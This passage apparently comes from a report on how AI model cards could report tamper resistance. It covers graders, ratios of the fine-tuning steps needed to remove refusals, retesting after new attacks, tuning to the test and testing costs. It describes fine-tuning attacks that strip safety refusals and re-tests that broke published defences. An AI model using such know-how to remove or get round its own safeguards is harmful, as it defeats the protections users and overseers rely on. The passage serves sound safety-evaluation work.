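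The entry would name the grader used with StrongREJECT, because the benchmark comes with more than one. Hossain and colleagues scored altered models with both a general-purpose language model following a set of criteria and a smaller model trained for grading. The first grader gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average of 0.85 after malicious attacks, with or without the CRL defence. The second gave the defended model 0.70 and the undefended one 0.76. A developer who chose the grader after seeing the results could present CRL as either useless or modestly helpful.

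The utility limit excludes attacks that wreck the model. Giving the starting score as well shows whether the defence had already damaged the model, which a percentage alone would hide. Reporting the refusal rate helps readers tell whether a lower score after an attack comes from more refusals or from worse answers. After malicious attacks, Hossain and colleagues' smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-weight version averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10%), so the smaller model's lower score came mostly from worse answers.

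The margin of error keeps readers from ranking models on chance differences. Heron's harm score is 0.03 below the reference model's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.04 if the two errors are independent, so the defence may have had no effect on the final score.

Naming the tester lets readers discount a developer's tests of its own product. The hours spent testing give some idea of the effort, and the date shows which attacks the testers could have known about and which computing prices apply.

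### Absolute and relative figures

Heron's tamper-resistance training tripled the number of steps an attacker needed, from 40 to 120. Some kinds of change affect that ratio less than they affect either number. If computing prices halve, the cost of each attack halves and the ratio remains 3. If a generally better fine-tuning method cuts the two figures to 10 and 30 steps, the ratio is still 3.

But an attack aimed at the defence could bring Heron down to 40 steps without changing the reference model's figure, and the ratio would then fall to 1. Published defences have failed in this way more than once, as the re-tests of RepNoise and SEAM showed. A relative figure therefore accounts for general progress in attacks, but not for attacks aimed at a particular defence, which are what have most often overturned claims about defences.

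A ratio of two published costs can also be wrong in either direction, whereas a single published cost can only be too high. If the testers searched for attacks on the defended model less successfully than on the reference, the ratio makes the defence look too strong, and if they neglected the reference, it makes the defence look too weak. The first error is probably more common, since a new defence takes more work to understand.

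Dividing one cost by the other also increases the uncertainty. If each cost could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Heron's ratio is 3, so the true value could then be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.

The choice of reference model depends on the question. Comparing the model under test with a version that lacks its defence shows what the defence added, but other developers can't use that version unless its weights are public. A fixed public model lets different developers compare their results and check their testing methods. It should be of similar ability to the model under test, or differences in the quality of answers will look like differences in resistance. The card should give the absolute results for both the tested model and the reference model, so that readers can calculate the ratio.

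### When to test again

Each new set of weights needs a new entry, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A new version of the test suite also requires a re-test, because otherwise the old result will appear alongside results from harder tests.

A newly published attack is the most urgent reason to retest. Testers shouldn't try it only on the reference model, because an attack designed for one defence may work no better than other attacks there. Running one new attack 40 times on an 8-billion-weight model would cost about $80, under the assumptions used for the full test below.

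ENISA counts the time spent inventing a new kind of attack towards a chip's score only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, testers assume attackers already have the technique. A model card could similarly stop counting the time spent inventing an attack once working instructions are public.

The 12-month limit covers changes too gradual to be noticed through any single event. ENISA expects to revise its tables from time to time because computing power grows, tools get cheaper and new ones appear. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long it takes to find and exploit a flaw. If agents can run the whole search for good attack settings, staff time will become a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

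A developer may lose interest in a model after releasing its successor, so someone else might have to re-test the older model, which open weights make possible. Old results should stay in the card with their dates, because a drop from 120 steps to 20 shows how quickly such figures can fall.

### Tuning to the test

A developer that knows which attacks are in the suite can train its model to resist them, as TAR's inventors did with one kind of attack. A good result against an attack used in training is little evidence that the model resists other attacks.

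Without a shared test suite, a developer can pick the tests its model passes. Casper and colleagues warn that the current lack of common tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A shared suite makes such gaming harder, but not impossible.

Under the safe standard, testers plan the attack around the particular design, and ENISA encourages chip-testing laboratories to look for attacks beyond its list of examples. A model test could likewise go beyond a fixed suite. The suite would produce the figures for comparing models, and an outside team would then have a set time, perhaps two weeks, to find an easier attack. If the team succeeded, the card would report that result separately, because teams differ in skill and the result would not be comparable between models.

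The outside team would get further in two weeks with the developer's help. Chip makers sometimes give testers special samples, such as chips with known secrets, and the scoring accounts for that advantage. An AI developer could supply the code for the defence and a copy of the model from before its tamper-resistance training. The developer should also have to state whether it trained against any attack in the suite, as Heron's invented entry does.

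### False assurance

People may read a good figure as a promise. This is less of a risk with ratings for safes because, according to Standards Malaysia, real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the test. The testers have drawings, prepared tools and no fear of arrest. A figure for an AI model tends to overstate how long the model will resist attack, because the developer tests for a few weeks before release, while attackers have years and can use methods that nobody knew at the time of the test.

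A card can reduce the danger by reporting what happened in the test, such as "Testers removed the refusals in 120 steps", which stays true whatever later attacks achieve. "Resists up to 120 steps" is a prediction that a faster attack would disprove. A card should never translate the number into "secure" or "tamper-proof", and a model that fails quickly should get no grade at all, just as chips that score below 16 get none.

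Leaving the figure out can also give false assurance. Many cards already report how often the released model refuses harmful requests, and a reader can easily mistake a 98% refusal rate for evidence of lasting protection.

### Models that score alike

If nearly every model fails, reporting almost identical scores may seem pointless. For example, a customer couldn't sensibly use TamperBench's worst-case scores to choose between the undefended 7- and 8-billion-weight models.

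The uniform result is still useful because it shows that a hospital or an official should not rely on any of these models' refusals against deliberate attack. Other measures may also distinguish models with similar final harm scores. Heron and its reference have final scores within 0.03 of each other but differ threefold in the steps needed. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

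A developer that claims no special resistance could run one strong fine-tuning attack with a proper search and, if the refusals collapsed, report the result with the words "no added tamper resistance claimed". The full entry would be for developers who say their safeguards withstand tampering.

### What the test would cost

Running nine attacks with 40 trials each takes 360 runs per model. The estimates below treat every run as 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and use the hardware speed and price of $2.50 per GPU-hour from the earlier table of attack costs. They also assume that scoring each altered model takes 15 minutes of GPU time for a model with 8 billion weights and proportionally longer for one with 70 billion. The last column includes the repeats and the same full process for a reference model of the same size, for a total of 810 runs.

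| Model size | Training, 360 runs | Scoring, 360 runs | Total | With repeats and reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | $490 | $225 | $715 | $1,600 |
| 70 billion weights | $4,300 | $1,970 | $6,270 | $14,100 |

These sums exclude any fees for a commercial grader, and they would be higher for an attack that needs more computing than ordinary fine-tuning. They are small for a company that can train such a model, but a university group testing twenty models of the larger size would need over $280,000. Testing every possible attack is infeasible for models of any size. Casper and colleagues call it computationally prohibitive, and note that nobody yet knows in general which attack settings are necessary and which are redundant.

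The European standard for safes lets testers abandon an attack once it has used more effort than an earlier success, because it can no longer lower the result. Under the same rule, if the first run on Heron reached the threshold at 120 steps, the other 359 runs could stop there too, and the training cost would fall from $490 to about $60. The testers would have to plan those runs to be short from the start, and would need a few longer runs to measure harm at the full budget.

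Staff time would probably cost more than computing. ENISA allows about three person-months for testing a new chip from scratch. At an assumed $15,000 a month, the same effort on a model would cost $45,000, three times the largest sum in the table. The fixed suite should need much less, since Hossain and colleagues' software can run a list of attacks and score the results from a single script. Most of the skilled work would go into searching for attacks that the suite doesn't contain.
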